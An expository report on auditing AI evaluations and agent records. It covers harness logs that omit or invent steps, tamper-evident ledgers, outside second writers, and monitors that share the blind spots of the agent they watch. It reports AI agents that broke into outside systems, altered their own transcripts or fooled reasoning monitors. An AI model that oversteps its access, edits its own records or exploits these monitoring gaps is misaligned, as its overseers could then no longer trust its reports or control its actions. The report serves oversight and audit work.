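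Turner and colleagues could not determine whether the companies had failed to submit articles or the journals had declined to publish them. Registration doesn't force anyone to publish, but reporting has improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Among trials that were not positive, the share published in agreement with the FDA rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. The exaggeration of the average effect halved. Journals and US law had strengthened registration and reporting requirements in the meantime, but comparing two groups of drugs can't prove that these changes caused the improvement.

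### Registering AI evaluations in advance

AI research has no equivalent of the FDA's system. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that, as of October 2025, AI research venues did not require researchers to register experiments in advance. Most current proposals are voluntary reporting standards.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. At a minimum, developers must state which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered those results in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports with this standard and recommended that developers publicly register an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in risk.

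Other proposals cover earlier stages. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has an item on whether the creators of an evaluation published a timestamped plan before building it, including their rules for selecting and excluding tasks. The template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) requires researchers to set a rule in advance for handling refusals and malformed answers. It also requires them to disclose how many prompts they tried and which models they tested during development. An auditor could use these disclosures to judge how much selection took place before registration.

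A timestamp proves only that a plan existed by a certain date. A developer could run ten tests in private, register the one with the best result and publish it as if it had been planned in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoided this problem by registering a plan for models that did not yet exist. After a pilot study on 14 models, the researchers registered their data, 11 test configurations and exclusion rules on 25 March 2026. They then applied the plan to six models released after that date.

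The plan calls for 132 sets of results, covering two tasks, 11 configurations and six models, so a reader can count how many are missing. Registering a plan in advance works well for outside researchers because they can't test a model before its developer finishes it. A developer has access to its own models months before release, so it would have to register before training produced the checkpoint, and an outsider would need evidence of when training produced it.

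Public registration can also be risky when the evaluation concerns dangerous knowledge. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* warns that a register could draw attention to hazardous research, even through noticeable gaps in its entries, and that researchers should not have to publish dangerous results. Depositing the plan with a trusted third party, as STREAM allows, would reduce this risk and still let an auditor check the plan.

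### Public tests and host-run tests

Outsiders cannot see when a company runs a public benchmark on its own machines. The company can download SWE-bench Verified, test 30 model variants overnight and delete 29 sets of results. A register will not show those results if the company never registered the tests.

A host can prevent this by keeping part of the test private. OpenLM's *SWE-bench*, a copy of the benchmark's documentation, describes this arrangement for SWE-bench Multimodal, a version with visual tasks. The host keeps the evaluation of its test tasks private, and developers submit their models' answers through an online tool.

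| Arrangement | Outside record | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public test on the developer's machines | None | Any run |
| Private scoring of answers that the developer submits | Every scored submission | Answers that the developer never submitted |
| Host runs the model | Every run by the host | Variants that the developer never sent |

To pick the best of 30 variants by their scores on a private test, a developer has to submit all 30, so the host's file will contain all of them. The developer could still use a similar public test to choose which variant to submit. The auditor should also ask the host for submissions under every account the developer used, since the developer could have made the failed attempts under one account and the reported one under another.

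The auditor also needs to check whether the host is independent of the developer. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and both sides agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the benchmark was only verbal. If a developer has its own copy of a private test and the answers, it can score its models without the host, and those runs won't appear in the host's submission file. The auditor should therefore ask the host who paid for the benchmark and who has copies of the tasks and answers.

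## When the audited system writes the records

In most of the comparisons so far, the missing run or score had been in a file before someone lost it or left it out. An AI agent's records can be incomplete from the start, because the harness that runs the agent also writes its transcript. If the harness doesn't record a step, there is no original to request and no deleted file to recover. An agent may also be able to change its own transcript. Agents did this in about 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

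### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves what such records can and cannot establish, using a simple model with these assumptions:

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It may leave out an action, but it never records one that it did not take.
- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway, accurately records what passes through it. The audited party cannot alter or forge these records.
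- A rule for reaching verdicts is "sound" if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

The proof compares two possible histories. In one, an agent sends emails *a* and *b*, each with a valid grant from the authorization server. In the other, it also sends email *c* without a grant and leaves it out of its log. The log lists only *a* and *b* in both histories, so a rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. A sound rule therefore has to return "undecidable", which is Lemma 1.

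If a developer supplies 1,000 harmless transcripts, they could come from 1,000 harmless test runs, or from 1,001 runs if the system tried to escape its sandbox in one and the harness saved no transcript of that run.

Refuting a claim is easier. Suppose the gateway's log shows that the agent sent email *c*, and the server's complete log of grants for the period contains none that covers *c*. Because both writers are accurate, the agent sent the email without a grant in every history that fits these records. The correct verdict is "contradicted", however many other records are missing (Proposition 1).

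Three corollaries describe when a sound rule can never return "supported":

- Corollary 1 covers missing actions. If a violation could always have occurred without changing the independent records, those records cannot support the claim. This is always true when the auditor has only the audited party's records, since there are no independent records to change.
- Corollary 2 covers approvals. If a policy requires a person to approve each action and its details, but the independent records don't show the approval of some action, the same records would fit a history in which nobody approved it.
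- Corollary 3 covers protected logs. An omitted action never enters the log, so the signatures, hash chain and any outside copies of the log's fingerprints are the same whether or not it happened. They verify in both histories.

These results are about what the auditor can know for certain. Lemma 1 shows that a history with an omitted violation is possible, but it doesn't show how likely one is. If a harness correctly recorded 50 runs that the auditor observed, that is some evidence that it records other runs too. But it is weak evidence against deliberate omissions, because someone who wanted to hide harmful runs could still record the harmless ones.

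### When the outside writer errs or can be bypassed

Errors by the independent writer can mislead the auditor. The auditor may support a false claim if the gateway fails to record email *c*, or report a violation that never happened if the authorization server loses a grant. The auditor therefore has to test both logs for completeness, even though neither belongs to the audited party.

A ledger can lose many records when several programs write to it at once. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, measured these losses in a ledger stored where the agent could not change it. When two programs wrote at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared without an error message, and the loss rose to 31.32% with eight. The software that read the ledger also skipped damaged lines silently unless it counted them separately.

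These figures come from one researcher's system, which wrote to a text file, so they aren't an estimate for commercial logging services. But test suites often run many agents at once. If a log with one entry per launch lost 9.66% of 1,200 entries, it would miss about 116 runs, probably from the busiest periods. An auditor who checks a log by launching test runs should therefore launch many at once, since a log that records single runs perfectly may still lose entries under load.

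Even an accurate log writer records only what reaches it. Zhao notes that the corollaries give necessary conditions, and that supporting a claim requires something more, such as a gateway that no action can bypass. If the agent has another network connection, its log and the gateway's log could match while both omit everything the agent did over that connection. The auditor needs evidence that other routes are closed, preferably from trying to use them.

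The assumption that the audited party never invents an action can also fail, for example if a harness records a test that never ran. The auditor then has to check for invented entries as well as missing ones.

### What tamper-evident logs protect

A tamper-evident log lets an auditor detect later changes to its entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes one for AI agents. It starts with a hash chain, in which each entry stores a hash of the previous one. If someone changes entry 40, its new hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. A party that controls the whole log could still rewrite the chain, so the auditor also needs someone else to hold a fingerprint of the log.

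To produce these fingerprints, the recorder divides the log into batches. It hashes the events of a batch in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until only one hash remains, called the Merkle root. With this structure, an auditor can confirm that one event belongs to a batch of 100 using about seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 events. The recorder then combines the batch's root, *M*, with the fingerprint of the previous batch:

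*R*(*t*) = hash of *M*(*t*) and *R*(*t* − 1)

It publishes *R*(*t*), a 32-byte fingerprint that contains none of the log's text, on a public blockchain. If someone later removes a whole batch, the next fingerprint will not match the remaining batches.

In tests on artificial workloads, the system detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry and every attempt to show different parties different versions of the log, with no false alarms. It typically took 48 microseconds per event. Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30, so cost is not a good reason to leave a log unprotected. The parties can use a timestamping service or a public log instead of a blockchain if they have already agreed on one they trust.

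The system protects only events that reach the recorder, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from its goals. They also warn that if an attacker takes over the machine, the system cannot guarantee that new entries are true. Older entries are safe once their fingerprint is public, but with batches of 100, up to 99 recent events may still be waiting for their batch to fill. Publishing more often shortens the wait but does not eliminate it.

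For test runs, a tamper-evident log is most useful if the harness records each launch before the run starts and publishes the fingerprint immediately. Nobody could later remove the record of a failed run without leaving a gap. A developer could still run tests outside the harness, but it would have to decide which ones to hide before it knew the results.

### What harnesses record in practice

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined sixteen publicly available frameworks for running AI agents. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record, and an outsider could not check that record without trusting the framework. Three kept a log that the software only added to, and the other thirteen had nothing comparable.

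An AI model made these judgements by reading the source code, and had to quote a file and line for each one. A model from another company also found no checkable record in any framework and agreed on 15 of the 16 ratings. Two people rechecked a sample of 33 of the first model's ratings and agreed with 26, but all 33 were for other features. The result is therefore plausible, but no person has directly confirmed it. It also excludes products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code. An organisation could still add its own outside log to any of the 16 frameworks.

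The researchers then tested whether a hash chain would expose a harness that wrote false records. In 14 runs, they made a coding harness called aider leave out one of the model's replies. In 14 others, they made it add a statement that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs because it covered exactly what the harness had written.

Some records were incomplete without any intervention. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also rejects calls that contain a setting it doesn't accept, and again saves neither the reply nor the rejection. When Dai and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 of the 28 records lacked at least one tool call, and 37 of the model's 412 calls (9%)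 were missing.

SWE-agent did not carry out the rejected calls, so for some audits it doesn't matter that they are missing from the transcript. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model ever attempted something dangerous needs them too, because a transcript without them shows only what the harness allowed.

The number of gaps also depended on the model. By a slightly stricter count, SWE-agent's records were misleading in four of 28 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 12 of 28 with DeepSeek V4 and 15 of 28 with GPT-5.5. An auditor who finds that a harness records one model's runs accurately should therefore check again when the developer changes models. The other harnesses did much better. Of the study's 365 unaltered records, 33 were misleading, and 31 of those came from SWE-agent.

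### What readers notice

The *Hearsay* benchmark also measures how well people and AI models can detect changes to a record by reading it. Dai and colleagues had five harnesses carry out 14 programming tasks, then changed one item in copies of 115 records. They removed an item from 46 copies, rewrote one in 28 and added one in 41. Each AI reader saw one record at a time and had to say whether someone had altered it. Twenty people did the same, and three of them judged each copy.

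| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Copies with an omission flagged | Unaltered records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 39% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 83% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 35% | 10% |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the best balance between catching alterations and avoiding false alarms, but it missed half of the alterations. Gemini found more, mainly because it was more inclined to flag any record as altered. DeepSeek flagged 22% of the records with an omission and 20% of the unaltered ones, so it could barely tell the two apart.

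Even Claude, the best of these readers, would produce mostly false alarms if alterations were rare. If 50 of 1,000 records had been altered, Claude would, at its current rates, flag about 24 of them and about 49 of the 950 unaltered records. About two-thirds of its flags would be wrong, and it would miss about 26 altered records.

The researchers deliberately made the alterations hard to spot. They revised their editing program until another copy of Claude Sonnet 5 could not reliably pick out the altered version from a side-by-side comparison. Cruder changes would be easier to find, but the harness's own omissions from the aider test were also hard to detect. When asked directly whether each record was faithful, Claude rejected seven of the 14 records with a missing reply and five of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected eight of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did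 better with the invented sentence, which Claude flagged in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11.

The AI readers were much better at explaining what had gone wrong in the software. They named the fault the agent had been asked to fix in 74% to 91% of the records, compared with at most 17% when they saw only the final code. But they overestimated how much of their evidence rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude classified 87% of the passages it cited this way, while a mechanical check found 69%. For Gemini, the figures were 96% and 41%. A detailed and correct explanation from an AI reader is therefore poor evidence that the record is complete.

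### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

A second writer is a component or party outside the audited system that keeps its own record of what passes through it. Dai and colleagues built one into the sandbox where the agents worked. It recorded every request from the harness to the model, every reply, every program the agents started and every file they changed. It stored these records in a ledger that the harness could not write to, and a public service timestamped them.

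Software then compared the harness's record with the ledger. It split each record into items, such as one reply, the contents of one tool call or one tool result. Items found only in the ledger were omissions, and items found only in the harness's record were either inventions or rewritten versions of something real. Each record format needed its own short set of rules for splitting the file and for exempting text that a harness legitimately adds, such as status messages.

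The researchers ran several tests, some of them easier than a real audit:

| Test | Alterations reported | Unaltered records wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False records written by aider during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Records used to develop the rules, compared with their originals | 98 of 115 | Not measured |
| New records, each read alone | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115, or 37 without exemptions added later |
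| GPT-5.5 runs on three harnesses, with rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs on two more harnesses, with the same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 results are the most convincing because the researchers had fixed every rule before the records existed. In the test on new records, they added some exemptions after reading the records, which reduced the false alarms from 37 to one. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 84 records means an upper limit of about 3.6% for the false-alarm rate. The rules were still strict enough to flag mismatched records, since the software flagged all 199 unaltered records that the researchers compared with the ledgers of unrelated runs.

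These false alarms involve items that appear only in the harness's record. The software also found real gaps, where calls were missing from the harness's record, in 15 of the 84 unaltered records, all from SWE-agent. The other four SWE-agent records with missing calls fell below the reporting thresholds the researchers had set in advance.

In the 84-run test, the software missed two alterations. One was an omission, and the other was a change to the last tool result of a run. The harness never sends that result back to the model, so the ledger had no copy of its text. On the new records, the software missed one omission and five inventions, some because they repeated text already in the ledger and others because the rules did not cover that part of the record. Most of the 17 misses on the development records came from SWE-agent, where the researchers had run the comparison in only one direction.

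The detection rate fell when the researchers gave an AI model the rules and the ledger and asked it to write fabricated records that the software would miss. The software caught 65 of 100. After a one-line repair made it stricter, it caught all 50 in a second round, but it also flagged two of 21 unaltered records from one harness. An auditor who relies on such rules should expect to revise them, and should test each revision on unaltered records.

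The ledger also has to record more than the conversation with the model. In another test, the researchers set up a harness to report failed software tests as passed, both to the model and in the record. The ledger's copy of the conversation contained the same false result, but the ledger had also recorded each program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. The exit codes exposed all 11 runs with a false result and raised no false alarms in 14 normal runs.

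These are strong results for short programming tasks. Each run lasted at most seven minutes, and nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on runs that last for days or involve hundreds of agents. The researchers also changed parts of records but never withheld a whole one. A ledger that lists every run should make a missing record easy to find, but only if the run took place inside the sandbox.

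### Choosing a second writer

The experiment assumed that whoever ran the sandbox was honest. If a developer runs the sandbox for its own tests, it controls both the record and the ledger, and their agreement proves little about the developer. An auditor then needs a second writer outside the company. The main designs have different gaps:

| Design | What it records | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
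| Gateway | Actions that pass through it, such as emails or web requests | Work inside the sandbox, and actions by another route |
| Model provider's copy | Requests to the model and its replies | What the agent's programs did, and calls to other models or accounts |
| Attested execution | Which program and model processed an input, and what came out | Runs outside the protected hardware, and changes to the input before it arrived |
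| Runs hosted by the evaluator | Everything the evaluator's sandbox captures | The developer's own tests, before or after |

A gateway is the best choice for checking claims about an agent's effects on the outside world. It records that an email went out, whatever the agent's log contains. But it may not identify the sender, as in Zhao's State E.

The model provider's copy covers steps that never leave the sandbox. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls from the 84 GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy was identical to the one in their ledger, and the comparison gave the same findings with either set. When they added two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. Those copies also matched, but an auditor who treated them as the full list would have missed more than a quarter of the calls.

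The researchers also looked up each call using an identifier they already had. These lookups confirm that the calls in the ledger are genuine, but they cannot reveal calls missing from it.

Attested execution uses a processor with a protected area that even the machine's operator cannot read or change. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes it for a funding agency that uses AI to help assess applications. An auditor can check the protected area from a distance in these steps:

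1. The auditor sends the machine a random number, so that it cannot answer with an old report.
2. The processor measures the area's initial code and settings by computing their hash. It signs a report containing this hash and the random number.
3. The auditor checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's certificates, and compares the hash with that of the approved program.

Software inside the area then runs the model and signs the output before it leaves. For each application, the agency records the original file's hash, the hash of the text the model received, the model and scoring instructions, the time and the result. The auditor can confirm from this that the agency used the approved model and did not change the score afterwards. Bicakci stresses that this does not show the score was fair or correct.

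In this design, the agency prepares the text, for example by removing hidden content, before it enters the protected area. The auditor therefore cannot tell from the signature whether the agency also removed something it should have kept. An auditor who has both the original file and the prepared text can check by comparing them.

Attested execution would prevent a developer from inventing a test result or attributing it to a different model. But the developer could still run 1,200 attested tests and supply only the 1,000 best, because each of those would pass verification. To expose the missing 200, the protected program would have to number its runs and continue the count after a restart. The count would still leave out tests run on ordinary hardware.

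If the evaluator hosts the runs, it can keep a ledger like the one in *Hearsay* and doesn't have to ask the developer for transcripts. This is usually the strongest design for new tests, because the evaluator knows how many runs it launched. The evaluator should still block other network routes and confirm that they are closed, as Dai and colleagues did for the GPT-5.5 runs. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the evaluator sees only requests and replies, and can't tell from them whether the model is the version the developer will release. Attestation could help the evaluator check this.

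After an incident, the auditor has only the records that existed at the time, so a developer has to choose its second writer before anything goes wrong. It is often best to combine several. For example, a developer could use a provider's call log to count its internal tests, a gateway to record their outside effects, and an evaluator's sandbox for the results it wants to publish.

### When a similar AI reads the records

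Auditors increasingly use AI models to search transcripts that are too long for people to read. If the model searching the transcripts comes from the same family as the agent, the two may share weaknesses. For example, Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that malicious instructions that take control of an agent also tend to deceive a monitor from the same family, and that AI judges tend to favor text they could have generated.

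They describe the problem with a model that engineers use for backup systems that fail together. Suppose a shared component, such as the underlying model, causes both the agent and the reader to miss a fault with probability γ. Otherwise, each misses it independently with probability *q*. Then:

chance that one of them misses the fault = γ + (1 − γ)*q*

chance that both miss it = γ + (1 − γ)*q*²

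With invented values of 0.10 for γ and 0.20 for *q*, each reader misses 28% of faults, and both miss the same 13.6%. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 7.8%. Adding more readers from the same family would never reduce the share that all of them miss below 10%, because every reader in the family misses that same 10%. Adding one reader that tends to miss different faults would help more than adding any number of similar readers.

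Choosing a different model family helps but does not make the readers fully independent. Some inputs are hard for all readers, including humans. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven families provided about as much information as two independent ones. They also cite an experiment from before modern AI, in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than expected by chance.

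The *Hearsay* results show no clear effect of the reader and the agent belonging to the same model family. Claude Sonnet 5 named the fault in 91% of the runs where it had also been the agent, 83% of DeepSeek's runs and 88% of GPT-5.5's. DeepSeek named it in 69% of its own runs and 81% of Claude's. But these were software faults, and the false records came from the harness, not the model, so the study did not test whether an AI reader overlooks misconduct by an agent of its own family.

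A mechanical comparison avoids much of this problem, because a fixed rule that checks whether two texts match is not prone to the same oversights as a model. It also makes better use of the outside ledger than the AI readers did. When Dai and colleagues gave the readers the ledger along with the record, their success at naming the fault barely changed on the main set of runs, though the researchers had not asked them to use the ledger to look for alterations. An auditor can therefore use software to find differences between the record and the ledger, then have people or an AI from another family investigate what caused them.

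## What a match, a gap or a missing record allows an auditor to say

Comparing the supplied set with an outside record gives the auditor a list of matches and differences, which the auditor then has to summarize in a few sentences for readers who will never see the records. The table gives the strongest sentence that each outcome supports, using the March test example with invented numbers.

| Outcome | Strongest sentence it supports | Sentence that goes too far |
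|---|---|---|
| Full match | "Every run in the provider's log for these accounts and dates has a transcript in the supplied set." | "The set is complete", unless other evidence shows that no run could bypass the log |
| Match with explained differences | "Of 1,200 logged runs, 1,188 have transcripts. The storage system's error log confirms that the developer lost the other 12." | "The 12 lost runs would not have changed the result." |
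| Unexplained gap | "At least 12 runs in scope have no transcript, so the set is incomplete." | "The developer withheld 12 runs." |
| No outside record | "The developer's records agree with one another, but we could not test whether they are complete." | "We found no missing runs." |
| Outside record lost | "The provider's log for 9 March no longer exists, so we cannot tell whether the set is complete for that day." | "No runs are missing from 9 March", or "Runs are missing from 9 March" |

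If there is no outside record, the statement "We found no missing runs" is literally true but misleading, because the auditor had no way to find any.

A single log entry without a transcript proves that the set is incomplete, provided that the entry is authentic and in scope.

The last two outcomes call for different follow-up. If nobody outside the company recorded the runs, the auditor can recommend that an outside party also log future tests. If a log existed and someone lost it, the loss is a separate finding about record-keeping, as in Zhao's State D.

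A single audit can produce several of these outcomes, such as a full match in the first week and a lost log in the second. The auditor should report each period separately, because one overall percentage would hide the days with no evidence.

### Telling a fault from concealment

To find out why transcripts are missing, the auditor can start by checking whether the losses cluster around bad results.

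Suppose the developer supplied 1,000 transcripts, of which 100, or 10%, are failures. The auditor then recovers all 200 missing runs from a backup, and 120 of them, or 60%, are failures. The corrected failure rate is:

(100 + 120) / (1,000 + 200) = 18.3%

The true failure rate is nearly twice the reported one. Of the 220 failures, 120 (55%) were missing, compared with 80 of the 980 passes (8%). If the losses were unrelated to the results, about 37 of the 200 missing runs would be failures, and chance could not plausibly explain 120.

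The correction is less certain if the auditor recovers only some of the missing runs. If the auditor recovers 50 at random and 30 of them are failures, the 95% interval for the failure rate of the missing runs is 45% to 74%, which puts the overall rate between about 16% and 21%. If the 50 are only the runs that happened to survive, the interval doesn't apply. The other 150 could all have passed or all have failed, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 10.8% to 23.3%.

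Even a strong link between losses and failures can have an innocent cause. A crash may both fail a run and prevent the harness from saving its transcript. To test this explanation, the auditor can separate the crashed runs from the rest:

| Runs | Supplied | Missing | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed with a crash | 10 | 112 | 92% |
| Failed without a crash | 90 | 8 | 8% |
| Passed | 900 | 80 | 8% |

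Among runs that didn't crash, failures were no more likely to be missing than passes. These figures fit a technical fault that mainly affects crashed runs. If most of the missing failures had ended normally, crashes could not explain why they were missing, and the auditor would need to investigate whether someone had selected runs by result. The figures don't fully clear the developer, because an engineer may have noticed the fault and left it alone.

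The auditor should then establish who could delete the files and when they disappeared. A deletion log may show whether an automatic cleanup job or an employee removed them. If the files disappeared before anyone or any program had scored the runs, nobody could have chosen them by their scores. A manual deletion the day after the auditor's request would be much more suspicious.

Disclosing the gap before the auditor found it also counts in the developer's favour. A developer that lists 200 lost runs when it delivers the set is not hiding that they existed, although it may have deleted them deliberately. Late disclosure is not as strong a sign of concealment, since the developer may not have known about the gap. The auditor should therefore record both when the developer learned of each gap and when it disclosed it.

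These tests can make one explanation more likely, but proving intent usually requires internal messages and interviews. An auditor without access to those should describe the runs as "absent from the supplied set" and avoid the word "withheld".

### Two incomplete accounts from other fields

In 2020, Facebook gave academics a large dataset on how its users interacted with links, through a research partnership called Social Science One. The New York Times reported in September 2021 that the US data covered only about half of Facebook's US users. It left out people who had not engaged with political pages enough to make their political leanings clear. Researchers had understood that the data covered all users, but a study of how Americans encountered political news would have described only the more politically active ones.

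Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino, found the gap by comparing the dataset with a report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. Both came from Facebook, so a match would have been poor evidence that the data were complete. But a mismatch between two records from the same company proves that at least one is wrong or that they cover different things. Facebook apologised and attributed the omission to a technical error. No public evidence shows that anyone left the users out deliberately.

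In the other case, the record stopped too early. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. The next day, Cruise showed a video of the crash to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

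According to the DMV's suspension order, the video the agency saw ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of it from another government agency, then asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video.

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators. It found that staff tried to play the full video, that a poor internet connection may have prevented regulators from seeing it all, and that staff then failed to describe the dragging in words. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that employees intended to mislead regulators.

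That conclusion came from a firm that Cruise was paying, and it did not settle the matter. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with US prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report to the federal road-safety regulator to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The report left out the dragging. The admission did not cover the meeting with the DMV. An auditor should assess intent separately for each document or statement, because one omission may be deliberate and another accidental.

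### Anthropic's fourth incident

Two disclosures by AI developers in 2026 also grew over time. Anthropic began reviewing its own transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organisations' systems in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. The models were attempting hacking exercises meant to be cut off from the internet, but an error had left the connection open.

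The developer's transcripts revealed these incidents, and the victims' logs apparently played no part. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not detected anything. PyPI, the public registry for Python software, did automatically remove a malicious package about an hour after Claude uploaded it, but Anthropic's account gives no sign that anyone traced the package to the company before its own review.

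In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. In its September account, Anthropic said it had used an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly.

In July, Anthropic described the 141,006 runs as those "where Claude could have obtained internet access". In September, it described them as runs where the company had believed this was possible. The September description is more accurate, because Anthropic had drawn up the list itself and the list was incomplete. The July statement that the earliest incidents dated to April was also wrong by about three months.

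Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. Software flagged 9.2 million that contained signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is much better evidence than the July count, but it is still a search of the developer's records by the developer's own model. Finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the search. A search that detected only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, even if nobody had used the known cases to design it. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found they would have missed the PyPI attack, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

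There is no public evidence that Anthropic concealed the fourth incident. The company found it while preparing data for an outside reviewer and published it before METR's investigation was complete, so an honest mistake is the more likely explanation.

Anthropic also withdrew its July claim that Claude believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After further tests, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it, and that it should not have relied solely on what Claude said it believed. A transcript can establish that a model wrote "this is a simulation", but an auditor needs other evidence to establish whether the model believed it.

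### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, OpenAI found the activity on 11 August and notified the government on 10 September.

OpenAI's records again revealed the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, describes a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the access from an email that OpenAI sent to a public inbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed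 to detect the breach.

By 15 September, the agency had confirmed that the vulnerability existed. This made OpenAI's account more credible, but it didn't show that the agent had used the vulnerability. To confirm that it had, investigators would need to find the agent's requests in the server's logs, and it is unclear whether they have. OpenAI's email also described a small test file that the agent had created on the server. If the file or a log of its creation still exists, investigators could compare the file's creation time with the agent's transcript.

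A third record, archived copies of the website, complicated the official account. According to *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026), the site's archived code directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed to get around a block to reach the data. The archive can't show what the agent did there, and at the time neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. If OpenAI's email is accurate, the agent did more than open a public page, since it also made the server carry out instructions.

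The number of affected websites depends on the definition of an incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts four government systems that the model reached. But the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with the other three appeared to be "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. According to the parliamentary documents, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The count is therefore one if it covers only successful intrusions, at least two if it includes failed attempts, and four if it includes all contacts.

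The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* includes a Reuters account of another OpenAI incident, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident until Reuters reported it. That choice is evidence about OpenAI's disclosure policy, but it doesn't show why the company waited to notify Australia.

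### Borrowing the language of assurance

Financial auditors have standard wording for different amounts of evidence, and AI auditors can adapt it. ISAE 3000, the assurance standard on which Zhao's definition of an auditable claim is partly based, distinguishes two levels:

- Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The practitioner states a conclusion directly, as in "In our opinion, the set is complete in all material respects."
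- Limited assurance rests on less work. The practitioner states it negatively, as in "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the set is incomplete."

An auditor who matches every run against a log that came straight from the provider may be able to give reasonable assurance. Comparing totals and asking the developer about differences would normally support only limited assurance. Readers can easily mistake the negative wording of a limited assurance conclusion ("nothing has come to our attention") for a clean result, so the report should describe the auditor's work alongside the conclusion.

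METR (2026) reported that it had completed "an initial scan" and "currently" had no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its own tests. The wording shows that the search was preliminary, but a reader can't tell how many transcripts it covered. Anthropic's September statement is more informative because it gives the number of transcripts and describes both stages of its search.

ISA 705 is the international standard for cases in which an auditor can't give a clean opinion. The wording of the opinion depends on whether the auditor found a material error or couldn't obtain enough evidence, and on whether the problem is "pervasive". A problem is pervasive if it affects many parts of the accounts, a substantial proportion of them, or something fundamental to understanding them.

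| Problem | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows an error | Qualified opinion: correct "except for" the error | Adverse opinion: the accounts are wrong |
| The auditor couldn't obtain enough evidence | Qualified opinion: correct "except for" the possible effects | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

An auditor would usually give a qualified opinion on a supplied set if the outside log were missing for one afternoon. If the auditor had no outside record for any of the runs, a disclaimer would be appropriate. An adverse opinion would fit the earlier example in which the missing runs nearly doubled the failure rate.

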